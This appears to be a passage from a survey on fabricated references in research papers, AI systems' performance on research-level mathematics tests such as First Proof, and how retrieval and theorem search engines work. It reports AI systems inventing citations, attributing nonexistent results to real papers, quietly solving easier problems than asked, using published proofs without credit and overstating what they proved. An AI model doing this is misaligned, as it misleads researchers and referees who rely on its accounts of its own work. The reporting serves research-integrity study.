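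Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and four colleagues published another audit, "Fabricated citations", as a letter in *The Lancet* in May 2026. It covered nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers in PubMed Central's open-access collection, from January 2023 to February 2026. The team's system looked up each reference's PubMed identifier, a number unique to one article. If that article did not match the reference, the system searched for the title elsewhere. The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, according to an announcement by the University of Eastern Finland, where one of the researchers works.

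Badalova and Mayr (2026) report in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* that the share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. Topaz told the journalist 林 (2026) in an interview for *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* that review articles had 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, compared with 10.6 in other articles.

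The two audits agree that the sharpest rise began in mid-2024, but their totals differ widely. Topaz's team found 4,046 invented references in just over three years, whereas Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 for PubMed Central in August 2025 alone. Part of the reason is that Topaz's team searched only the open-access portion of the archive. A bigger reason is probably that the team excluded references without a PubMed identifier, nearly a quarter of the total. An invented paper has no identifier of its own, so the system could catch it only if the reference carried a wrong one.

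According to Practical Neurology, the letter included an estimate of how many flagged references were fabricated, but not of how many fabricated references the system missed. Its count is therefore best read as a minimum. Zhao and colleagues' estimate is probably closer to the true scale, but it can't be used to identify which references are fake.

### What the audits cannot show

Neither audit can show whether a model produced a given reference, or which model did. The letter mentions paper mills (businesses that sell fake papers) and deliberate misconduct as other possible causes. Topaz described 11 papers that one journal published in a single year, with the same two authors recurring. The papers contained 15 fabricated references across several unrelated fields, which is hard to explain by ordinary carelessness.

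It is also unclear whether the models had access to search. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, attributes almost all the fakes to general chatbots that write references without looking anything up. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the rise may have come as late as 2024 because AI search and research assistants arrived then. Topaz attributes the delay to the 100 to 200 days biomedical papers take from submission to publication, but that does not explain why preprints, which appear within days, followed the same pattern. In *NitiBench+*, models that searched invented very little, which supports Tay's view, but those results come from later models and a different task.

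The audits also don't show how many fakes authors removed before publication. Suppose a model invents 10% of its references and authors catch 95% of the fakes. About 0.5% of the remaining references will be invented, the same as if the model invented only 1% and authors caught half. The rate of invented references in published papers can therefore rise while models improve, if more people use them and fewer people check the references. Tay cites a survey in which 41.5% of 97 researchers said they copied reference entries without checking them.

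Checking citations does not always catch invented references either. Topaz began the audit after using a chatbot to polish a commentary. The chatbot added an invented reference, which Topaz missed when checking the citations, and a journal editor caught it.

### How archives, journals and conferences have responded

Most invented references get past existing checks. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv passed its moderators, whose job did not include systematically checking reference lists. They also compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with their later journal versions and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained. In the *Lancet* audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers.

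In May 2026, arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who submit work with "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check what a language model wrote. Invented references and leftover chatbot instructions count as such evidence. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research integrity experts welcomed the rule but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale. Both audits stop before May, so they cannot show whether the ban has had any effect.

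Badalova and Mayr report that ACL 2026, a leading conference on language technology, found citations to nonexistent work in more than 100 accepted papers during its final checks. *Testing Our Foundations* reports that the number of confirmed invented references at SIGCSE TS, a smaller conference on computing education, rose from three in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

*The Lancet* automatically screens submissions for references it cannot find in databases. In *追问“幽灵文献” 对话《柳叶刀》副主编* (林, 2026), deputy editor Sabine Kleinert said the journal will reject a paper over inappropriate invented citations even after initially accepting it. Kleinert added that current tools cannot reliably recognise the most convincing fakes. They also flag many real references by mistake, so an editor still has to check the results by hand.

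Some journals now punish authors as well as rejecting their papers. In October 2026 the Chinese journal *Science Technology and Engineering* (科学技术与工程) said it would retract published papers with fabricated references and refuse all work from their authors for three to five years, or permanently, according to 岳's *人工智能虚构史料、伪造文献频现，多家期刊声明抵制* (2026). The journal also counts citing a real paper for a claim it does not contain as fabrication, so an editor or reviewer has to read the cited paper to enforce that part of the rule.

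## How models do on research-level mathematics, and how their proofs go wrong

How good models appear to be at research mathematics depends on what a test asks for and who marks the answers.

### What the tests measure

Short-answer tests are the easiest to mark. FrontierMath, for example, has several hundred unpublished problems that take specialists hours or days to solve, but each answer is a whole number or a formula, so a program can check it. But a correct answer does not show that the reasoning was sound, because a model can calculate a few small cases, guess the pattern and get full marks without proving anything.

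Tests of full proofs require the whole argument, which an expert in the field usually has to read. Epoch AI's benchmark of open Erdős problems avoids the need for an expert reader by accepting only proofs written in Lean. Tests of recall require the model to supply theorems that somebody has already proved. Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence of success at another.

### Estimating how many theorems a model knows

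Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, tried to count the theorems that nine models can name. They asked each model 30,000 times to list 20 theorems, kept the names that matched a page on Wikipedia, MathSciNet or ProofWiki, and merged different names for the same theorem. This left 702 different theorems for GPT-4o.

A model may know theorems that it never happens to list. To estimate how many, the team used a relative of the Good–Turing method, which treats things seen only once as a sign of how much remains unseen. Let $n_s$ be the number of theorems that the model named exactly $s$ times. If someone collected $t$ times as many further answers, the classical estimate of the number of new theorems in them would be

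$$n_1 t - n_2 t^2 + n_3 t^3 - \cdots$$

Li and colleagues chose $t = 100$ to look far ahead. The first three weights are then 100, −10,000 and 1,000,000, so a few chance repetitions could change the answer enormously. They therefore used a smoothed version that keeps only the first few terms and shrinks each one. With six terms, the first three weights become about 5.8, −14 and 19.

| Model | Theorems named | Estimated total | Share named |
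|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 84% |
| Llama 3 3B | 1,035 | 1,331 | 78% |
| GPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 148 | 241 | 61% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 60% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 19% |

The estimates change the ranking. For example, GPT-3.5 named more theorems than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o has the higher estimated total. The totals are probably best read as the number of theorems a model would eventually name in reply to one particular prompt, because the method can't detect a theorem that a model could state on request but would never include in a list. It is hard to believe that a Llama model with 3 billion parameters can state more theorems than GPT-4o, or that Claude 3.7 Sonnet can state only 201. A more likely explanation for these estimates is that some models give almost the same list every time.

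Naming a theorem is also much easier than stating it with all its hypotheses. Every theorem in the count has a name and a page in a reference work, unlike nearly all of the 9.2 million statements that Alexander and colleagues collected. The study therefore provides little evidence about specialised results, and newer models have replaced all the ones it tested.

### First Proof's first batch

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians published ten questions from their own research in *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026). Most of the questions were lemmas from larger projects. Each question's author had a proof of about five pages or less but had not put it online, so a model could search for related work but could not recall the answer. The group posted its solutions in encrypted form and released them on 13 February.

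Before the release, the authors gave the questions to GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think, without any follow-up, and commented on the best attempts. Only two of the ten answers were essentially correct. One answered Tammy Kolda's question about solving a large system of equations efficiently, with a faster method than Kolda's own. Kolda then searched for the main idea and found it in an older paper, which the model had not cited. The other correct answer, to a question by Joe Kileel, used a different argument from Kileel's, although the question was a variant of a theorem Kileel had published in 2024.

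The attempts failed in different ways. Shmuel Weinberger found that the attempts on his question relied on a false theorem about when a map must leave some point where it is. Sliding the whole number line to the right is a counterexample, since every point moves. In Nikhil Srivastava's question, about polynomials whose roots are all real numbers, the proof never used the fact that the roots were real, so it could not have worked, because the claim is false without that assumption. On Daniel Spielman's question, Gemini claimed to have a proof but was vague at the decisive point. ChatGPT said that it could not answer the question, but gave a correct partial result.

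The questions were open to anyone during the week before the answers came out, and AI companies tried them. Howlett (2026) reports in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* that the companies' internal systems did far better than their public models. But the organisers did not grade these entries or control how much people helped the systems. OpenAI acknowledges in *First Proof submissions* that for some problems it had people choose the best of a few attempts to present.

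### The second batch

For the second batch, the organisers ran the systems and arranged the grading themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes ten new problems, each with an unpublished human proof of at most eight pages. The people who wrote the problems first tried the candidates on models including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with a limit of 30 minutes. The organisers dropped two candidates because a model found literature that led quickly to the answer. In these trials the models solved none of the ten problems that remained, so the batch was probably harder for them than a random sample of research lemmas.

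The four participating systems were ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own and three harnesses, which are programs that call models many times and use them to check and improve the work. ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, and the UCLA Moonshot Harness relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro, while Princeton's Momus used Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each system received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to answer without human help.

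Thirty experts graded the 39 submissions, with two or three reading each one. The submissions carried animal names such as "Ocelot" to hide which system had written them. A solution was essentially flawless if it needed at most changes of style. It needed minor revisions if the referee would trust a mathematician in the field to fix it without anyone checking the correction. It needed major revisions if it had a flaw that would take significant work to repair, and the referees recommended rejection if the strategy did not look salvageable. A correct and comprehensible proof could not be graded below minor revisions, however bad its citations were.

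| System | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Princeton Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

The first two grades counted as a pass. ProofCouncil passed on six problems, UCLA and ChatGPT on five each, and Momus on one. Momus's developers reported that timeouts had corrupted some of its calls. Howlett gives ProofCouncil's score as "six or seven" and explains that some grades were borderline. ProofCouncil produced nothing for problem 6 because of repeated errors from OpenAI's servers. The organisers think it would plausibly have solved that problem, since ChatGPT on its own did.

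Seven of the ten problems had a passing answer from at least one system. ProofCouncil's best result was on problem 5, about a heat equation with random noise. It used a different approach from the human authors and proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result. In another case, Howlett reports, the human authors had thought of the same strategy as the system but found it too tedious to pursue.

### What the referees found when they checked the sources

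Referees often complained that the systems proved routine steps in great detail and hurried over the difficult ones. At a hard step, a system might write that the claim followed from "standard arguments", or cite a paper that did not contain the claim. On at least eight of the ten problems, referees found missing or incorrect references in at least one submission.

The clearest fabrication was in ChatGPT's answer to problem 4, which the geometer Larry Guth contributed. ChatGPT stated a theorem practically equivalent to the one it had to prove, attributed it to Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by Guth, and deduced the answer from it in a few lines. The paper exists, but its Proposition 9.1 is nothing like that theorem. On problem 10, Momus invented a definition of the required property and cited a paper written before anyone had defined that property in the necessary generality.

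Smaller errors can be just as serious. On problem 5, ChatGPT cited a result as holding for every starting point, but it holds only for almost every one, which allows a set of exceptions with probability zero. Those exceptions were the main difficulty of the problem. The referees thought a non-expert could easily miss this error.

Systems also used published work without crediting it. Problem 2 was a variant of a conjecture about the shortest possible paper Möbius band. Richard Schwartz had proved the conjecture in a paper published in 2025, and he changed the setting for the problem so that a system could not simply quote the old theorem. Three of the four systems solved it by translating Schwartz's proof, which they could have remembered or found online. Parts of two solutions matched the paper, including the labels on its diagrams. ProofCouncil and UCLA did not cite the paper, and ChatGPT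 cited it only as background for a different part of the argument.

All this made grading slow. Abouzaid told Harvard FAS that a main finding was "how hard it is to check these solutions".

### The third batch

In the newest round, in October 2026, the organisers tested five systems on ten more problems, with human proofs of up to 12 pages. Referees now scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, according to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), which also lists the entrants. Wrong answers could earn negative scores, so submitting nothing was better than submitting a bad proof. Kalai and colleagues recommend penalising wrong answers in this way.

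First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven on its own. It describes each result as an improvement of two problems, which implies that it now credits ProofCouncil with solving seven in June. Costs fell to $1,888 for ProofCouncil and $36 for GPT-6 Astra. Every problem was solved by at least one system. Humanize, which uses the open-weight model Kimi K3, solved none, and every proof it submitted contained major errors.

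MerLean, another harness built on GPT-6 Astra, solved only four problems, so a harness does not always improve on its base model. Siege, an entry from Anthropic using Claude Opus 5.5, declined five problems and solved three of the other five. The negative scoring may have led Siege to decline more problems, but Siege did not enter the June test, so there is no result to compare this one with.

A score of seven out of ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The problems also differ from batch to batch, so part of the improvement could be because the later problems happened to be easier.

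Citations remain weaker than the mathematics. The referees judged them adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. The next batch is due in January 2027.

Models do not seem to need web access to solve such problems. In *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra in their own harness, Ansatz, on the third batch with web search turned off. It solved nine problems, one of them only after the team lifted the time limit. But a second model graded these answers by comparing their conclusions with the published ones, which is a much weaker check than having experts referee the whole proof.

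The same researchers also measured how well a model checks its own work. On the June problems, the model instances that proposed intermediate results (mostly lemmas) also judged them, and rejected only 3 of 831. An instance that had not written the arguments then reviewed 206 of the accepted results and rejected 20. The 206 were not a random sample, but self-checking clearly let many doubtful results through.

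### How this fits with the year's famous proofs

AI systems settled several famous open problems in 2026, although the best public model failed on three of ten First Proof problems. In May, OpenAI announced a disproof of the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old Erdős problem about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture followed in July, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. The Lean archive for the Riemann proof has 17 million lines, according to Number 10's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), far more than any group of referees could read.

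In October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems at once. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% are full solutions and another 27% settle special cases. A complete Lean proof accompanies 42% of the results. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three results and repaired 14 others. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it fully solved roughly 6% of them.

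That rate is far below GPT-6 Astra's 70% on First Proof, but the tasks differ. Somebody has already found a fairly short proof for every First Proof problem. An open problem may not have a fairly short proof, and the people who failed to solve it have already tried the obvious approaches. Epoch AI's benchmark is harder still, because Thomas Bloom chose its 68 Erdős problems partly for difficulty. With $300 to spend on each problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two, and four other systems solved none.

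Epoch AI also points out that people announce successes more often than failures, so famous proofs alone do not reveal a success rate. They show what the strongest systems can do at their best, but are much weaker evidence that the next lemma a user asks for will be right.

### Four ways a proof goes wrong

In *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026) used the authors' comments on the first batch to sort the errors into four types.

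The most familiar error is the invented citation. On a question in algebraic topology, several attempts attributed nonexistent lemmas to a well-known paper by Hill, Hopkins and Ravenel, and one cited a paper that does not exist.

In "premise smuggling", a model presents an important claim as common knowledge, without a proof or a source. A reader who checks the bibliography will not find the error, because the claim has no citation.

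A model can also change the problem without saying so. Lauren Williams asked for a Markov chain, a process that moves at random between states, that spends a specified share of its time in each state. The rules for moving could not use the polynomials that define those shares. Several attempts used a textbook method that builds a chain directly from the desired shares, which the question ruled out. In another question, Paul Nelson asked for a single function that works in every case of a certain kind, and some attempts constructed a different function for each case. The models admitted in some attempts, but not all, that they had solved an easier problem.

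Finally, a proof can consist of correct local steps that do not fit together. Mohammed Abouzaid asked whether a certain kind of surface made of flat faces can always be smoothed. The two best attempts correctly smoothed the surface near each corner but failed to join the pieces. One relied on keeping the regions around the corners separate from the regions around the edges, which is impossible because every edge ends at a corner. In the other, smoothing the corners changed the shape near the edges, so the method for smoothing edges no longer applied.

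These types overlap. When ChatGPT attributed a nonexistent proposition to Guth's paper, it both invented a citation and assumed what it had to prove. Other errors, such as Srivastava's example of a strategy that could not have worked, fit none of the types well.

### The Φ⁴₃ measure

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee's main example of premise smuggling is Martin Hairer's question from the first batch, about random fields on a three-dimensional torus, a box whose opposite faces are joined. A field roughly assigns a number to every point of the box, although these fields are too irregular to have exact values at single points. The Φ⁴₃ measure, from quantum field theory, specifies how likely different fields are.

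Hairer asked whether adding the same smooth function to every field gives a measure equivalent to the original. Two measures are equivalent if they agree on which events have probability zero.

Simpler distributions show that both answers are possible. If people's heights follow a bell curve and everyone grows by 5 centimetres, the curve moves but still gives some probability to every range of heights, so the old and new distributions are equivalent. If a number is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, adding 2 moves it to between 2 and 3. The old and new distributions then have no outcomes in common, and mathematicians call them mutually singular.

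The models' wrong answer used a simpler measure called the free field. It behaves like the bell curve, because adding a smooth function gives an equivalent measure. The argument has three steps:

1. The Φ⁴₃ measure is equivalent to the free field.
2. The free field is equivalent to the shifted free field.
3. The shifted free field is equivalent to the shifted Φ⁴₃ measure, by step 1.

If step 1 were true, the answer to Hairer's question would be yes. The corresponding statement is true in two dimensions, but step 1 is false in three dimensions because the Φ⁴ measure and the free field are mutually singular. Yet step 1 is called "a fundamental result in constructive field theory" in one of the proofs that Banerjee and Bhattacharjee examined.

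The argument fails because its premise is false, but the Φ⁴₃ measure could still be equivalent to its shifts. Hairer and Jacopo Peroni prove that it is not. They examine the field at finer and finer resolution, given by a number $N$, and calculate a quantity that tends to zero when divided by a suitable power of $\log N$, with an exponent between 1/2 and 1. Adding a smooth function to the field contributes a term that grows at least as fast as $\log N$, so the ratio no longer tends to zero. The event that the ratio tends to zero therefore has probability 1 under the original measure and 0 under the shifted one.

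In another answer, GPT-5.2 Pro found a note on Hairer's website with a very short sketch of the proof, and cited it as a detailed proof. The note led it to the right conclusion but did not supply the proof the question asked for.

### An audit of eight proofs

To find out how common the first two types of error are, Banerjee and Bhattacharjee generated eight proofs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a mid-tier model from 2025, and all eight were wrong. Three were for Hairer's question, two for Nelson's and three for the question in algebraic topology.

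The proofs contained 22 citations. An automatic search matched 16 to real papers and was inconclusive for the other six. The audit therefore found no confirmed fabrications, but it did not rule them out. The search accepted a match on a single author's surname, and it passed one reference that gave the mathematician Ravenel the wrong initials.

The researchers read the eight proofs by hand and found at least one important unsupported premise in each. They also built a program to detect such premises. It searched for phrases such as "well-known" and "standard argument", then used a small language model to check whether the sentence made a significant claim without support. The program found unsupported premises in four of the eight proofs. In the other four, no such phrase accompanied the premise. For example, one proof expanded a power of a sum using the rules of ordinary algebra, which don't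 hold for these random fields. Another applied a real theorem where its conditions weren't met.

The program's five confirmed warnings were all correct, which the researchers report as 100% precision. But every proof in the sample contained an unsupported premise, so this result gives little indication of how often the program would raise a false alarm on a good proof. False alarms could occur because mathematicians often write "it is well known that" in correct papers.

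Eight proofs by one model, on three questions, are far too few to show how common each error is. The researchers also chose those questions because the first batch had shown these errors on them, and they judged the premises themselves. A stronger model might make different mistakes, but the June referees independently reported that much stronger systems also called hard steps standard in their submissions, so this error is not limited to Gemini 2.5 Flash.

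*Viva La Vida* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly declared a problem solved with the value 3/5 and wrongly dismissed a known limit of 2/3 as too weak. Of the three other models assigned to check the proof, two rejected it for mathematical reasons. The third returned a technical error, which the system recorded as a rejection.

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee conclude that retrieving sources would help with invented citations but not with the other three types. This may be slightly too pessimistic about unsupported premises. The literature contradicts the false premise about the Φ⁴₃ measure, so a system that looked up every such claim might have caught it, though it would first have had to recognise that the claim needed checking.

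### Rare or just difficult?

Models do worse on specialised results than on famous ones, but specialised results also tend to be harder, with more technical definitions and more assumed background. When a model gets an obscure lemma wrong, the lemma may have appeared too rarely in its training data, or the mathematics may be too difficult for the model.

Williams, one of the organisers of First Proof, told Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, that the unsolved problems in the second batch tended to be further from anything in the literature than the others, but were not clearly harder. Before the test began, the problems' authors had recorded how much work the problems took, or would take.

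| Problem | Human effort | Submissions that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 7, topology | a few hours | 4 of 4 |
| 1, computability | several days | 3 of 4 |
| 4, geometry | about two weeks, at a third of full time | 0 of 4 |
| 10, operator algebras | two or three weeks for a strong graduate student (estimate) | 0 of 4 |
| 5, random heat equation | four to five weeks | 1 of 4 |
| 6, lattices | four to five months | 2 of 3 |
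| 2, Möbius bands | about four years, on and off, for the original conjecture | 3 of 4 |

The effort a problem would take a person does not reliably predict whether the systems solved it. Problem 2 best shows how much the literature matters. Schwartz expected that a good graduate student who knew the 2025 proof could solve the new version fairly quickly, but that someone who did not know it might need years. Problem 6 fits this explanation less well, because two systems produced flawless solutions even though its authors said that there was little literature on the underlying conjecture and that their argument was quite different from the closest paper.

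Williams's explanation came after the results, so knowing which problems the systems had failed to solve may have influenced it. Human effort is also an imperfect measure, because it can include time spent working out what to ask. First Proof measures how far a new problem is from published work, whereas rarity, in the sense used for recall, is the number of documents that state an existing result.

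A better test would vary rarity while keeping difficulty the same. One could write several hundred new lemmas, randomly assign each to appear in 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 training documents, and train a model on the documents. Random assignment should make the groups equally difficult on average. The tester would then describe each lemma informally and ask the model to state it with all its hypotheses. Testing the model on another group of lemmas, left out of the training text, would show how often it could derive a statement it hadn't seen.

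In a second task, the tester would supply the exact statement and ask the model to use it in a short proof. Suppose the model correctly states 80% of the lemmas that appeared in 1,000 documents and 20% of those that appeared in only one, but uses both groups equally well when given the statements. Rarity would then explain the difference in recall. With 100 lemmas in each group, chance could easily produce a gap of up to about 14 percentage points, so the test could detect only larger gaps.

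None of the mathematics tests described above does this. Kandpal and colleagues came close for general knowledge when they deleted documents and retrained their model, but their questions needed only a short factual answer. A mathematics version could avoid retraining by using existing models and published lemmas. The tester would pair rare lemmas with common ones that a model proves equally often when given the statement, then compare how often the model recalls them. The paired lemmas might still differ in unmeasured ways, such as how easily someone could guess the hypotheses from the conclusion.

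## How retrieval works and how theorems are indexed

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model answers using retrieved passages, so it doesn't need to remember a lemma if the search finds the exact statement. The search then becomes the weak point, because the right passage may be one statement among millions.

### From documents to an answer

The program first splits the documents into passages, called chunks. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), who named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words. Ju, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Matlas* that naive chunking can break up mathematical statements, which might leave a theorem's hypotheses in one chunk and its conclusion in the next. Very long chunks are also a problem, because embedding models cut off long texts. When Xue, Zhang and colleagues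 (2026) tested search on program code in *Embeddings vs. Grep*, embedding search did worse than keyword search when it embedded whole files, but better when the files were cut into pieces of 1,000 characters.

An embedding model then turns each chunk into an embedding (a list of numbers). When a question arrives, the program embeds it too and looks for chunks whose embeddings point in nearly the same direction. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

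$$\cos(q, d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\|q\|\,\|d\|},$$

where $q$ is the question's embedding and $d$ is the chunk's. Suppose the question is (3, 4) and two chunks are (4, 3) and (4, −3). All three lists have length 5, so the first chunk scores (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96 and the second scores (12 − 12)/25 = 0. Real embeddings often have thousands of numbers.

Comparing the question with every chunk would be slow, so large systems use an approximate index. A common kind links each embedding to some of its neighbours. The search starts at one embedding, keeps moving to a neighbour that is closer to the question, and stops when no neighbour is closer. It examines only a small part of the collection but sometimes misses the best chunk.

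Many systems then rerank the results. An embedding model processes the question and each chunk separately, so it can embed all the chunks in advance but can't compare the two texts in detail. A reranker processes them together and gives the pair a new score. This takes much longer, so the system reranks only the top candidates, perhaps 100, and can't recover a chunk that the first search missed.

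Finally, the program puts the best passages into the prompt with the question, and the model generates its answer as usual. The original system was slightly more complicated. It ran the model on each passage separately and combined the results:

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z} p_\eta(z \mid x) \prod_{i=1}^{N} p_\theta(y_i \mid x, z, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}).$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ is an answer with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_N$, and the sum runs over the top few passages $z$. The retriever gives each passage a weight $p_\eta(z \mid x)$, which is larger when the passage's embedding is closer to the question's. The product is the probability that the model writes the answer given that passage. Suppose two passages have weights 0.7 and 0.3, and the model gives the answer "Florence" a probability of 0.9 with the first passage and 0.2 with the second. The overall probability of "Florence" is 0.7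 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69.

This formula let Lewis and colleagues train the retriever and the model together using only questions and answers. Training increased the weight of passages that made the right answer more likely, so nobody had to label which passages were useful.

A model can still answer from what it learned in training when its prompt contains retrieved passages. On one set of questions, the 2020 system was right 11.8% of the time when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer. Drawing on trained knowledge improves accuracy, but an answer can then appear next to a source that does not support it.

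### Searching more than once

The results of a single search depend heavily on how the user words the question. Current systems often let the model run searches, read the results and try again with different words. Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, built a deliberately simple agent of this kind with three tools. The first runs a search, stores a ranking of up to 1,000 documents and shows excerpts from the top five. The second shows excerpts from further down the ranking, and the third opens a document and displays part of it. After 210 seconds, the program blocks the tools and prompts the model to answer with what it has found.

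The test had 830 questions, each requiring an average of about six documents from a collection of 100,000. The agent's search tool only matched keywords, but the agent answered 83.1% of the questions correctly with GPT-5.5 and 74.6% with GPT-5. An earlier agent, also using GPT-5, had scored 58.3% with keyword search and 73.0% with embedding search. But that agent got only five documents per search, and Hsu and colleagues had tuned their keyword search for long documents. Much of the apparent advantage of embeddings in the earlier test therefore seems to have come from a poor keyword setup.

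A search agent like GPT-5.5 can miss a document that its search has found. Its searches returned 94.7% of the necessary documents somewhere in their rankings, but the model received further excerpts from only 73.6% of them and opened or cited 58.9%.

### Rare words in a query

Keyword search ranks passages by the words they share with the query, and the standard formula, BM25, gives rare words more weight. If a word occurs in $n$ of $N$ passages, its weight is roughly $\log(N/n)$. In a collection of a million passages, a word found in half of them gets a weight of about 0.7, while a word found in ten gets about 11.5. A search for "Koras–Russell cubic" should therefore place the few passages containing that name near the top of the results.

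Embedding models can fail to find passages about rare names. Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*, compared BM25 with an embedding model trained on ordinary questions. On similar questions, the embedding model found a passage with the answer in its top 20 results 80.1% of the time, against 64.4% for BM25. On simple questions about named people, places and things, BM25 did better, with 72.0% against 49.7%. The embedding model did well on the most common names but much worse on rare ones, even though retrieval is supposed to help with rare facts.

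Further training on one type of question largely fixed the problem for that type. On questions about where a person was born, the embedding model's score rose from 25.4% to 73.9%, although none of the names in the test had appeared in the training questions. Most of the improvement came from changes in how the model embedded passages rather than questions. Before this training, it placed passages about different people's birthplaces close together, which made them hard to tell apart.

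Embedding models have improved since 2021 but still handle rare terms poorly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends keyword search for them and for terminology newer than the embedding model's training data. Such new terminology is common in research.

Keyword search fails when the query and the passage use different words. In *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026), it ranked a correct passage first for only 22.7% of a set of human-written questions about scientific papers. A search for a lemma may fail for the same reason if the user doesn't know its name and describes it in general terms.

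Xue and colleagues found a similar division in code search. Embedding search beat keyword search mainly when the query lacked the rare identifiers in the code. When a language model added likely identifiers to the query, keyword search matched or beat embedding search on all four sets of Python queries. A model could similarly add likely technical terms to a mathematical query, but only if it had learned those terms.

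The researchers could not predict which method would work better on a given query, but combining the two rankings beat either one alone. A common way to do this, used for physics papers in *A Reproducible Benchmark and Evidence-Retrieval Software Framework for Silicon Detector R&D Literature* (2026), gives each passage a score of

$$\frac{1}{60 + r_1} + \frac{1}{60 + r_2},$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are its ranks in the two searches. (The two terms can also have different weights.) A passage ranked fifth by both scores 0.031, which beats the 0.026 of a passage ranked first by one and fortieth by the other.

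The best method also depends on who writes the query. *SAGE* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on 200,000 scientific papers and found that BM25 did about 30% better than retrievers based on language models. It attributes the gap to agents writing queries as lists of keywords, even when the original question was a full sentence.

### Why searching for papers misses lemmas

Most search tools for mathematics search for papers and rely heavily on titles and abstracts, so they almost never find the many lemmas that appear only in later sections.

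One mathematician needed a theorem that classifies algebraic objects called abelian p-Lie algebras. A book credited it to a 1967 work, but the mathematician skimmed that work's hundred or so pages several times without finding a proof. The theorem search engine built by Alexander and colleagues returned the statement as its first result when given a one-sentence description. The statement was Theorem 2.7 of a 2009 paper, "Isomorphism invariants of restricted enveloping algebras", whose title gives little hint of it.

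### Building an index of theorems

The engine, released in February 2026, treats each of 9.2 million statements as a separate document. More than 99% come from arXiv, where authors usually supply their papers' source files in LaTeX, a typesetting language. LaTeX has commands that mark where a theorem begins and ends, but authors can define their own, so no single method finds every theorem.

Alexander and colleagues used three methods to extract theorems from papers. The main program converted each paper into a tree of its parts and picked out the theorems, which gave 6.9 million statements from 422,000 papers. If that failed, another program compiled the paper with an added package that recorded each theorem, which gave a further 1.8 million. The last method searched the raw text for the commands that mark theorems and found about 540,000. The team also expanded authors' own abbreviations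 and discarded obvious fragments, such as statements ending in "let".

The language model DeepSeek V3 then described each theorem in a "slogan" of at most four plain English sentences, without symbols. For Thales's theorem, a slogan might be "An angle whose vertex lies on a circle and whose sides pass through the ends of a diameter is a right angle." Slogans help because embedding models handle symbols badly and mathematicians usually search in words. Writing all the slogans cost about $4,000, or roughly one cent for every 23 theorems.

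The engine embeds each slogan as a list of 4,096 numbers using the model Qwen3-Embedding-8B. At four bytes per number, the whole collection would take about 150 gigabytes, so for the first stage of a search the engine reduces each number to a single bit, which cuts this to about 5 gigabytes. It keeps the 200 to 800 slogans whose bits differ from the query's in the fewest places. The second stage ranks these by cosine similarity, using the full numbers. A search takes about three seconds.

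Short queries work badly because the slogans are much longer. The engine handles this by repeating the query, so "Landau equation" becomes "Landau equation Landau equation". Users can choose to favour highly cited papers, but this would push many specialised results down the list.

### How often it finds the right theorem

To test the engine, three research mathematicians wrote 111 descriptions of theorems from memory. They had not seen the collection or the slogans, so they could not copy the wording the engine would search. A language model and a second mathematician then checked that each description matched a theorem in the collection.

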